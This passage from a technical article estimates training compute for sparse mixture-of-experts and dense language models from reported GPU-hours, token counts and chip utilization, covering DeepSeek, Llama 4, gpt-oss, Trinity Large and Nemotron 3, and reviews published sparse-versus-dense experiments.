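| Operation count, tokens on one side | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.0 times |
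| Operation count, tokens on both sides | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.8 × 10²² | 2.0 times |
| Implied utilization | 10–19% | 2–4% | about one fifth |

The twofold difference in operations comes from 1.65 times as many active parameters and 1.2 times as many tokens. The rest of the 10.5-fold difference in hardware time, a factor of 5.3, comes from utilization. Assuming the same utilization for both models would therefore give a 10.5-fold difference in compute.

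This division depends on the two models' token counts covering the same text. If the dense model's count covered both sides of the translation and the sparse model's only one, the two runs would have needed about the same number of operations. In the opposite case, the dense run would have needed four times as many. The number of steps matters even more. If the dense model trained for more steps and its utilization matched the sparse model's, the whole 10.5-fold gap would be a difference in operations. Patterson and colleagues say that the dense model needed about ten times the computational resources, but their table of measured speeds doesn't include that model. Their statement probably reflects the core-years, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

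The 600-billion-parameter model also translates much better than the dense one, so comparing the two understates the advantage of the sparse design. The 12.5-billion-parameter model is a closer match, with an average BLEU of 36.7 against the dense model's 36.9. The dense model took 124 times as many core-years to train but, at 300,000 steps, only about six times as many operations (1.7 × 10²² against 2.9 × 10²¹).

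The sixfold figure is the less reliable of the two because it uses the token count that implies an impossible 79% utilization for the small sparse model. Counting both sides for both models would leave the ratio at about six, but if the small model's batches were half the listed size, the ratio would be about 11. Longer training of the dense model would raise it further. The two models perform equally well only on average, since the dense one translates better from languages with little training data. The dense model trained to convergence, while the sparse one stopped at a trillion tokens, so part of the 124-fold gap may be time the dense model spent on its last small improvements.

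## What reported GPU-hours show for sparse models of 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish both the chip time and the token count of a large sparse model. For recent models with both figures available, the operation counts imply utilizations of 10 to 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has the most complete figures.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the short rule gives

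6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report also lists the chip time by stage. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800s, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed the chips could have performed

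2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, and dividing by the pre-training hours alone gives an implied utilization of 35% of the 16-bit peak. Dividing by the total hours gives 33%, or about 17% of the FP8 peak.

This is unusually fast for a sparse model. The hours imply 1,543 tokens per second per GPU, while NVIDIA's tuned benchmark of the same model reached 1,412 on H100s, which have faster links. DeepSeek wrote its own software to exchange tokens between chips while they calculate, which may explain the difference. The hours may also leave out time lost to interruptions. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 hours, and 14.8 times that is exactly 2.664 million, so the company probably multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens. Any interruptions were probably short, since DeepSeek reports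 that it never had to return to an earlier copy of the model.

The widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is the 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and does not reflect what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. During post-training, DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason. The 5,000 GPU-hours for this stage equal about two and a half hours on the 2,048-GPU cluster, so they can hardly include the training of R1.

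*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict DeepSeek's figures. It gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and calls the agreement "remarkably good". The agreement is partly luck, because the paper applies a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters, which happens to give 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the number DeepSeek used. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a later model with 284 billion parameters, the same rule would give 5.7 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used 32 trillion, so the rule is a poor substitute for a missing token count.

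*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train (30.84 million H100-hours), and cites the gap as evidence of better algorithms. But Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, Llama's training also took about 11 times as many operations, so the two models ran at about the same utilization.

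### Nine models compared

The table below applies the same method to two models from Meta, one from OpenAI, one from the American start-up Arcee AI, and four 2026 models from DeepSeek and NVIDIA. The inputs come from the developers' reports and model cards, except for the length of Arcee's run, which the company gave to the press. Capacity is the number of FLOP the chips could have performed at their 16-bit peak. For a B300 in an eight-GPU server, that peak is about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. Dashes mark missing figures.

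| Model | Chip | Million chip-hours | Number format | Total / active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Operation count | Capacity | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2.66 | FP8, partly | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | H100 | 5.0 | unclear | 109 / 17 | 40 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 2.38 | unclear | 400 / 17 | 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
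| gpt-oss-120b | H100 | 2.1 | unclear | 117 / 5.1 | – | – | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Trinity Large | B300 | 1.62 | unclear | 400 / 13 | 17 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | – | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | – | – | 284 / 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | – | – | BF16 and 4-bit | 121 / 12 | 25 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | – | – | mostly 4-bit | 550 / 55 | 20 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | – | – |

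The default suggested earlier for sparse models, 25% of the 16-bit peak, would give compute estimates within 10% of the operation counts for both Llama models. The estimate would be 28% too low for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5 times too high for Trinity Large.

### Llama 4

Meta's model card gives the chip time for the two Llama 4 models released in 2025, Scout and Maverick. Microsoft's copy of the card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, figures that also appear in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. According to Meta, both models have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 16 experts and Maverick has 128. NVIDIA's copy of the card, *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, describes the hours as pre-training and mentions fine-tuning separately,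 so the hours and token counts should cover the same work.

Maverick took 108,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and Scout took 125,000, even though Maverick has more experts, which usually slows training. Scout handles texts of up to 10 million tokens, ten times Maverick's limit, and training on longer texts may have slowed it down. The token counts are approximate, so the true difference may be smaller.

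Meta used a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as a teacher for the smaller ones. The published total of 7.38 million hours is exactly the sum of the hours for Scout and Maverick, so it leaves out Behemoth's own training. It may or may not include the time Behemoth spent teaching. A teacher that processes the same text as its student uses about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so one with 170 billion active parameters would use 340 billion FLOP per token. That is more than three times the 102 billion that 6ND gives for a student with 17 billion. If Meta ran the teacher during the reported hours, the chips did more useful work than the table shows.

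### gpt-oss-120b and missing token counts

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 but not the exact size of its training data. The model card, *gpt-oss*, describes the data only as "trillions of tokens" but reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. OpenAI's developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, lists 117 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones.

When a model's token count is missing, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of thousands of published models, calculates it by multiplying the dataset's size by the number of passes over it, or the number of training steps by the tokens per step. OpenAI's phrase "trillions of tokens" is too vague for either method, so we have to estimate the count by dividing the hardware estimate of compute by 6 × 5.1 billion.

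| Assumed utilization (16-bit peak) | Training compute | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 98 trillion |
| 30% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 73 trillion |
| 25% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 61 trillion |
| 15% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 37 trillion |
| 6% | 4.5 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |

At 30% utilization, the model would have trained on about 73 trillion tokens, twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3 and far more than any other model in the comparison. That is possible, but it seems more likely that utilization was lower, that some of the hours went into reinforcement learning, or both. Low utilization is plausible because only 4% of the model's parameters are active, so the chips do little arithmetic relative to the time they spend moving tokens around. The chip time appears in the "Pretraining" section of the card, which suggests that it excludes reinforcement learning. But the sentence refers to the whole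 "training run", and it is unclear where that run ended.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer GPU-hours than gpt-oss-120b, although it has about 70% as many active parameters (3.6 billion). At equal utilization, it would have processed only about a seventh as many tokens. The two models therefore probably didn't go through the same training, so we couldn't infer one model's token count from the other's.

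For gpt-oss-120b, 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 1.1 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ if most of the GPU-hours went to pre-training. Assuming 40% utilization of the FP8 peak instead would give 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies almost 200 trillion training tokens. That assumption would be optimistic, since DeepSeek-V3 reached only 17% of the FP8 peak.

### Trinity Large

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, trained on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300 GPUs. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, which the company published during the run, gives the same cluster. The run took 33 days, according to company figures reported by The Decoder, so the chip time is

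2,048 × 33 × 24 ≈ 1.62 million hours

and the implied utilization is 10%. The model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, and comparing those tokens adds up to 19% to the operation count. Including this work would raise the utilization to at most 12%.

By the 6ND rule, each B300 in this run performed about 227 trillion useful FLOP per second, almost exactly what each of Meta's H100s achieved with Llama 4 Scout. The run therefore did not show the doubling in speed over Nvidia's previous generation that VentureBeat attributes to the B300.

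Sirovatka and colleagues mention several factors that could have slowed training. Theirs was one of the first large runs on B300s, and the GPUs had recurring faults. Early versions of PyTorch didn't fully support the chip, some later versions ran more slowly, and an upgrade late in the run sped up training by about 5%. The model is also extremely sparse. It sends each token to four of 256 experts, plus one shared expert, which leaves 97% of its parameters inactive. The team chose fewer, larger experts per token to speed up training, so a design with finer experts might have been even slower. They don't break down the lost time, and the 33 days may include periods when the cluster wasn't training.

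For runs like this one, with a very sparse model on a new type of chip, 10% is therefore a better lower limit than the earlier default of 15%. Beam, another sparse model trained on B300s, reached 18% including restarts, but it is slightly less sparse.

The reported price is a poor basis for estimating compute because it probably includes costs other than chip time. VentureBeat attributes $20 million to this single run, which would be more than $12 per chip-hour, six times the rental rate DeepSeek assumed.

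Multiplying a cluster's final size by the length of the run can also overstate chip time. Arcee trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, on 10 trillion tokens each. The report lists clusters of 512 H200s for them, but Mini started on 64 GPUs and Nano on 256, so this method would overstate the chip time for the early part of Mini's training eightfold. Operation counts don't depend on cluster size, and they give 6 × 10²² FLOP for Nano and 1.8 × 10²³ for Mini.

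### How much utilization sparsity costs

The models in the comparison differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of sparsity. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing small models on H100s, matched for size, languages and length of training. With 4 experts, the median sparse model needed 1.17 times as many GPU-hours as a dense model. The ratio rose to 1.44 with 16 experts and 1.69 with 32. Average MFU fell from 35.7% for the dense models to 22.0% with 32 experts, a factor of 1.62, which accounts for nearly all the extra time.

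An outsider who estimated the compute of the 32-expert models from their GPU-hours and the dense models' utilization would overestimate it by about 60%. The models in this study are tiny, at around 60 GPU-hours per run, and a large developer can narrow the gap in utilization with better software. It can almost close, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, which reached 35% utilization.

A run from October 2026 falls in the middle of the range. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes further training of a small NVIDIA model for Indian languages. In a test on 128 H200s, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H100, each GPU ran at 254 to 261 trillion FLOP/s, about 26% of the peak. Steps took about 11.5 seconds, so if each used the full batch of 16.8 million tokens, the 6ND rule with 3 billion active parameters gives 205 trillion FLOP/s,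 or 21%. The software presumably counts some operations that the rule omits, and "3 billion" is rounded.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3

For most large open models of 2026 in the comparison, training compute can be estimated only by counting operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, Pro and Flash, and its introduction has no table of GPU-hours like the one for V3. Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the count for V3. At V3's speed per GPU, this would take 7.9 million H800-hours, although DeepSeek may have used other chips.

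Attention adds fairly little to Pro's training compute, even though the model can handle a million tokens. Training started with texts of about 4,000 tokens and moved to longer ones in stages. Pro also combines earlier tokens into groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others before comparing them, and compares only the most recent 128 tokens individually. At 4,096 tokens, this comparison work adds roughly 6% to the 6ND figure. It added 15% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which compares all tokens.

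DeepSeek's chip time, if published, would include some extra work to recover from instability. When training became unstable, the developers returned to a slightly earlier copy of the model and temporarily switched to a different routing procedure, which made training about 20% slower. DeepSeek used this procedure only at those times and describes the overall slowdown as negligible.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra partly in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, which complicates hardware estimates. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion tokens in a mixture of BF16 and NVFP4. For the larger Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) reports about 20 trillion tokens, with most of the large matrix multiplications in NVFP4 and the more sensitive layers in 8-bit or 16-bit formats. The operation counts, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Super and 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Ultra, don't depend on the format, but a hardware estimate would,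 because the 4-bit peak of NVIDIA's latest chips is at least four times their 16-bit peak. The utilizations in the table come from runs in FP8 or probably BF16. A good 4-bit run could exceed them, so the 25% default might be too low for it.

Estimating Ultra's training compute from its parameter count can give a figure that is too low. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model's two extra prediction heads share the same parameters, so the count includes those parameters once even though the chips compute with them twice. The error is small because each head has only one attention layer and one sparse layer.

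### Why reinforcement learning breaks both methods

The operation counts above cover only pre-training. Recent models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Both estimating methods assume that chips spend their time on forward and backward passes over existing text, but in reinforcement learning the chips also have to generate that text.

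Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so if the model writes G tokens and trains on T of them, the compute is roughly

C ≈ active parameters × (2G + 6T)

Developers often discard answers, for instance when every answer to a problem is right and there is nothing to learn from comparing them, so G can be much larger than T. Models that score the answers add further compute. An outsider who knows only the number of pre-training tokens can't calculate any of this. Even if G were published, 6ND would be wrong because it counts 6 FLOP per parameter for every generated token, when the correct figure is 8 for tokens used in training and 2 for the rest.

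Text generation complicates hardware estimates because it can run far below a chip's peak speed. A model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the active parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used for two FLOP per token, so a chip generating a single text performs at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating many texts at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. A dense model would need to generate about 295 texts at a time to reach the peak, even ignoring attention.

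Sparse models need to process many more texts at once. Trinity Large's router sends each token to four of 256 experts, so an average expert receives only one token in 64. The chips that share the experts would need about 19,000 texts at once to keep the experts fully busy. Long answers make this harder because each text needs its own memory for attention. Some chips may also sit idle while the longest answers finish.

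Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro generates a trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trains on half of them. Generation takes 9.8 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, adding 2.5% to the pre-training compute. If generation runs at 3% utilization, while pre-training and the training part of reinforcement learning run at 30%, reinforcement learning adds 12% to the chip time. Its average utilization is then 6.5%, so assuming 30% for those hours would overestimate their compute almost fivefold.

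The same utilizations could explain gpt-oss-120b's 2.1 million GPU-hours. If half of them went into reinforcement learning at 6.5% and half into pre-training at 25%, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and pre-training would have used about 31 trillion tokens, similar to the other recent models. OpenAI hasn't published how the hours were divided, so this split is only an illustration.

The latest training methods add more hidden compute. DeepSeek trained a separate V4 specialist for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them on text that this model generated. NVIDIA used a similar final stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each teacher that processes the new model's text adds 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to the 2 for generating the text and 6 for training on it. Training the specialists takes further compute. NVIDIA also used separate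 GPUs for generation and training during reinforcement learning, so even its measured utilization would depend on which group of GPUs it covered.

For DeepSeek-V3, these problems hardly matter, because post-training took only 0.2% of the reported chip time. For the 2026 models, the share is unknown, and the operation counts in the table are best read as lower limits on total training compute. Databases may also count the missing part inconsistently. Epoch AI excludes fine-tuning from its totals but relies partly on developers' descriptions to decide what counts as fine-tuning, so two companies that did the same work could end up with different totals. Reporting chip-hours separately for pre-training and post-training would remove much of the uncertainty, and reporting how many tokens the model generated and trained on would allow a proper operation count.

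## Training experiments that compare sparse and dense models

Sparse and dense models can differ in size, training text, operations and chip time, so an experiment has to hold some of these equal and let the others vary. Most experiments use equal operations, and sparse models usually do better in them. Their advantage is smaller when chip time is equal, and it can disappear when the models have the same total number of parameters.

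### What can be held equal

An experimenter can give two models the same amount of some resource and compare their losses, or train both to the same loss and compare how much of the resource each needed. The invented example below uses the second method.

Suppose a sparse model has 8 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones, and a dense model has 2 billion parameters. The dense model reaches a target loss after 100 billion tokens and the sparse one after 120 billion. Both train on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and utilization is 40% for the dense model and 20% for the sparse one. Each chip draws 600 watts in the dense run and 450 watts in the sparse run, where it is idle more of the time.

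| Resource | Sparse model | Dense model | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 billion | 100 billion | Dense |
| Training operations | 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Sparse |
| Chip time | 1,000 hours | 833 hours | Dense |
| Energy used by the chips | 450 kWh | 500 kWh | Sparse |
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 2 billion | Dense |
| Operations per token when in use | 2 billion | 4 billion | Sparse |

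Each model does better on three of the six measures, but some of these results could easily reverse. At 25% utilization, for example, the sparse run would take 800 hours and use less chip time than the dense one. The cost of serving the finished model depends on both of the last two rows, because the sparse model does half as much arithmetic per token as the dense model but needs four times the memory.

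The same reversal happens in real experiments. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models on 1.64 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and compared their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better). Five sparse designs with the same type of router scored between 33.93 and 34.72, and a dense model with the same amount of active feed-forward computation fell within that range at 34.49. Sparse models with other routing methods scored between 32.76 and 36.14. A dense model with the same total parameters did better than all of them, scoring 29.36.

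Ternovtsii and Bilak stress that the larger dense model used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token as the sparse models. But the sparse models' feed-forward blocks were so narrow that attention and the output layer accounted for nearly all the arithmetic. In total, the larger dense model used only about a quarter more operations per token, so the sparse design lost a lot of quality for a small saving in computation. A comparison that equalizes only the feed-forward operations can therefore be misleading about the whole model.

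### Early comparisons

The Switch Transformer, a family of sparse models from Google, sends each token to a single expert per sparse layer. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) compared it with Google's dense T5 models and reported pre-training up to seven times faster with the same computational resources. They matched Switch-Base to T5-Base in operations per token. Both are encoder-decoder models trained to fill in missing words.

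One benchmark in "Switch Transformers" trained each model on 32 TPU v3 cores and measured how long it took to reach a loss threshold of 1.50. Switch-Base had 128 experts in every other layer.

| Model | Loss after 100,000 steps | Hours to reach the chosen loss | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (dense) | 1.731 | not reached in 100,000 steps | 1,600 |
| T5-Large (dense) | 1.550 | 131.1 | 470 |
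| Switch-Base (sparse) | 1.561 | 62.8 | 1,000 |

The sparse model Switch-Base does the same arithmetic per token as the dense T5-Base, but it processed 38% fewer examples per second. It still learned much more from each example. It was about twice as fast as T5-Large, which had a similar loss after 100,000 steps. The speed-up therefore depends on which dense model is used for comparison. A dense model with the same operations per token is small, and it may need a very long time to reach a loss that a larger dense model reaches sooner. For much larger models, Fedus and colleagues reported a fourfold speed-up over T5-XXL, the largest T5.

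Google's *GLaM* (2021) compared a sparse model with OpenAI's GPT-3. GLaM has 1.2 trillion total parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-3, but only 97 billion active ones, against GPT-3's 175 billion. It scored better on average over 29 language tasks and took 456 MWh to train, about a third of GPT-3's 1,287 MWh. Sparsity doesn't explain that saving. GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion, so the counts are

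6 × 97 billion × 600 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for GLaM

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3

GLaM's full training run used slightly more operations than GPT-3's. It used far less energy because it ran on newer chips, Google's TPU v4 instead of the V100, with better software. It is fairer to compare the two models after GLaM had trained on 280 billion tokens, when it had already caught up with GPT-3. By then it had used 213 MWh, a sixth of GPT-3's energy, and about half as many operations. The sixfold reduction in energy combines a factor of about two from fewer operations and a factor of about three from the hardware and software. Even the twofold difference in operations may not be due to sparsity alone, since GLaM came a year later and used training text that Google had filtered for quality.

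Patterson and colleagues made a stronger claim, that large sparse models can use less than a tenth of the energy of large dense ones without losing accuracy. The GShard translation models offer some support, although much of their tenfold gap in core-years may reflect low utilization or longer training. But in the same report, training the 1.5-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer took 179 MWh, about twice the 86 MWh for the dense T5. GPT-3 used more than 50 times the energy of the sparse translation model, but the two did different tasks and were trained on different chips. Tenfold energy savings are therefore possible but not typical.

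Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta (2021) made a more careful comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained sparse and dense models of several sizes on the same data and compared them by the number of operations used in training. At modest compute budgets, the sparse models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute. The advantage shrank as the models grew, though the largest sparse model, with 1.1 trillion total parameters, still outperformed a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model trained with the same compute. The gap also varied greatly between tasks and types of text, and the sparse models had no such advantage after fine-tuning, so a speed-up measured at one model size on one test is not a reliable estimate for others.

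### Equal active parameters: OLMoE

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) compared a dense model with a sparse one while designing its open sparse model, *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). The dense model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the sparse one had 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active. Ai2 trained each on 130 billion tokens with 128 H100s and kept all settings unrelated to the experts the same. The sparse model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, and therefore about a third of the operations.

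The sparse model was only about twice as fast in time to match the dense one, because each GPU processed 23,600 tokens per second in the sparse run and 37,500 in the dense run. The dense run took about 960 GPU-hours, and the sparse model needed about 510 to match it. By the 6ND rule, utilization was 19% for the sparse model and 30% for the dense one. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the memory needed for the extra parameters and expect better software to reduce the difference.

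Comparisons between finished models are much less informative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the final OLMoE scored 54.1%, while Ai2's earlier dense model OLMo-1B scored 32.1%. But DCLM-1B, another dense model of about the same active size, scored 48.5%. It is named after the data collection that supplied 95% of OLMoE's training tokens, so better data may account for about three-quarters of the 22-point gap.

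### Equal total parameters and compute

A sparse model with the same active parameters as a dense one always has more total parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by comparing sparse and dense models with the same total parameters and the same number of training operations. The sparse models could train on more tokens because they use fewer operations per token.

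The researchers first searched for a good sparse design, then varied the share of parameters active for each token. The table shows part of their results for models with about 6.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices. The loss is in bits per character of held-out text.

| Model | Active share | Tokens processed | Training FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 68 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 |
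| Dense, longer training | 100% | 130 billion | 5.45 × 10²¹ | 0.4594 |
| Sparse | 9% | 605 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4665 |
| Sparse | 20% | 316 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4543 |
| Sparse | 53% | 130 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4670 |
| Sparse, repeated data | 20% | 316 billion (68 billion distinct) | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4590 |

The best active share was about 20%, both here and for models with about 2 billion parameters. A much smaller share applies too few parameters to each token, while a much larger one uses up the compute budget after fewer tokens.

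The dense model trained with equal compute is a weak baseline in this table because it processed only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half the usual 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have done better with the same compute. The longer dense run reached 20 tokens per parameter, but the best sparse model still had a lower loss with about half the compute.

At 2 billion parameters, where even the shorter dense run processed 30 tokens per parameter, the sparse models had a smaller advantage. The best sparse model had a loss of 0.4857, against 0.4921 for the dense model with equal compute. A dense model with nearly twice the compute did better than both, with a loss of 0.4808. Li, Xuyang and colleagues included these longer dense runs partly because sparse models usually have lower utilization. If sparse training took twice the chip time per operation, the dense design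 would be better at 2 billion parameters and the sparse design at 6.5 billion.

At both sizes, the best sparse model processed about 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with equal compute. To test whether it needed that much new text, Li, Xuyang and colleagues trained the larger sparse models on only the 68 billion tokens that the dense model had seen, repeating them as needed. At a 20% active share, the loss was 0.4543 with 316 billion distinct tokens and 0.4590 with 4.65 passes over the 68 billion, still well below the dense model's 0.4736. Two passes over 158 billion tokens gave 0.4549. Moderate repetition therefore raised the loss only slightly, though it did more harm on some tests of knowledge and mathematics.

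### Very small models and short training

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 small models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters. At each model size, they held the active parameters and training tokens constant and varied the number and size of the experts. They trained most models on about 20 tokens per active parameter.

At 10 and 20 million active parameters, every sparse model did worse than the dense one. The sparse models did better when trained longer, with 20 times the data at 10 million and five times the data at 20 million. Li, Rothermel and colleagues concluded that sparse models need a minimum amount of training compute before the extra experts help.

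The lengths of the runs make this plausible. Each step used about a million tokens, so the 10-million model's original budget of 200 million tokens covered only about 190 steps. In that time the router had to learn where to send tokens, and each expert received only a fraction of them. The longer run had about 3,800 steps.

The exact sizes should be read with caution, however. The "10-million" model has only about 111,000 parameters outside its vocabulary matrices. The researchers also trained all the models with the same learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), which they chose to suit models with more than 100 million active parameters. They found that the best rate depends on both active and total parameters, so the one they used may have suited the small models poorly.

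The paper is also inconsistent about the size at which sparse models start to do better. Its main text says that they often beat dense models from 50 million active parameters upwards. But in an appendix table that averages five runs of each kind at that size, the dense model has the lower loss, 5.38 against 5.70. That difference is far larger than the variation between runs. The table's columns may be reversed, or it may come from a different setup, but the threshold is uncertain until someone resolves the discrepancy.

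At the larger model sizes, adding experts kept improving the results up to the highest ratio tested, where the model had 128 times as many feed-forward parameters in total as each token used. In another experiment, the researchers split a dense model's feed-forward block into smaller blocks but kept all of them active, which made the model worse. This suggests that the benefit of a mixture of experts comes from having more parameters to choose from rather than from dividing the block up.

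This differs from the best active share of 20% that Li, Xuyang and colleagues found, but the two experiments hold different quantities fixed. *Slicing and Dicing* fixes the number of active parameters, so another expert increases the stored parameters but adds almost no operations. Li, Xuyang and colleagues fix the total, so a lower active share means fewer parameters work on each token. The first comparison suits a developer with plenty of memory, and the second suits a developer whose model must fit on a particular machine. Recent large models with 3 to 10% of their parameters active are therefore not necessarily too sparse.

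### The objection about memory and communication

Operation counts leave out the time spent on memory access and communication. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, argue that comparing models by these counts favours sparse models, because a sparse run can take more chip time for the same number of operations. If both models also train for the same number of steps, the sparse one in effect gets a larger training budget.

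Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the parameter itself, its gradient (the adjustment calculated in the backward pass) and the values the optimizer stores. For the OLMoE pair, that comes to about 21 GB for the dense model and 110 GB for the sparse one, excluding activations. The sparse model's chips also have to exchange gradients and update parameters for all the experts.

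Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, call these costs a "capacity tax", since they grow with total parameters. They call the work of choosing experts, moving tokens and running many small multiplications a "runtime tax". They express the combined effect as

sparse GPU-hours ÷ dense GPU-hours = (sparse operations ÷ dense operations) × (dense speed ÷ sparse speed)

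where the operations are those needed to reach the same quality, and speed means useful operations per GPU-hour. For the OLMoE pair this gives

1/3 × 37,500 ÷ 23,600 ≈ 0.53

or about half the GPU-hours. A sparse design saves chip time only if it reduces the operations by more than it reduces the speed. The small multilingual models with 32 experts described earlier took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense ones. Such a model would have to reach the same loss with at least 41% fewer operations to break even.

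The slowdown also changes with model size. *EMO* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 128 experts made a training step 1.08 times as long at 1.1 billion active parameters and 1.72 times as long at 4 billion, although the operations per step barely changed in either case. A very sparse design could therefore slow a large run more than small experiments suggest.

Better software can remove much of the speed penalty of sparse models. Tao and colleagues measured training speed on eight B300s while increasing the number of stored experts and keeping the active parameters nearly constant. Ai2's old software, designed for dense models, became slower as the number of experts grew. One reason is that it gathered each layer's full set of weights from the other chips for every small batch, including the weights of experts that processed few tokens. The new software keeps each expert on its assigned chip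 and sends the tokens there, and its speed stayed fairly close to that of a dense model. The test used random routing, which spreads tokens more evenly than a trained router usually does, so a real run could be slower. It also measured only speed, not how good a model each hour of training would produce.

### Comparisons at equal training time

To test quality directly, Du, Gunter and colleagues trained dense models at three sizes on 20 tokens per parameter and timed each run. They then trained sparse models for the same total time on the same number and type of TPUs. Only one layer in four was sparse, and each token used two experts in each of those layers.

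For each size, the table shows only the sparse model with the shortest training steps in their main comparison. The English score is an average over seven tasks for the first pair and nine for the others. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | English tasks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.4 billion | 128 billion | 63.3 | – | – |
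| Sparse, 256 experts | 2.1 billion | 264 billion | 65.0 | – | – |
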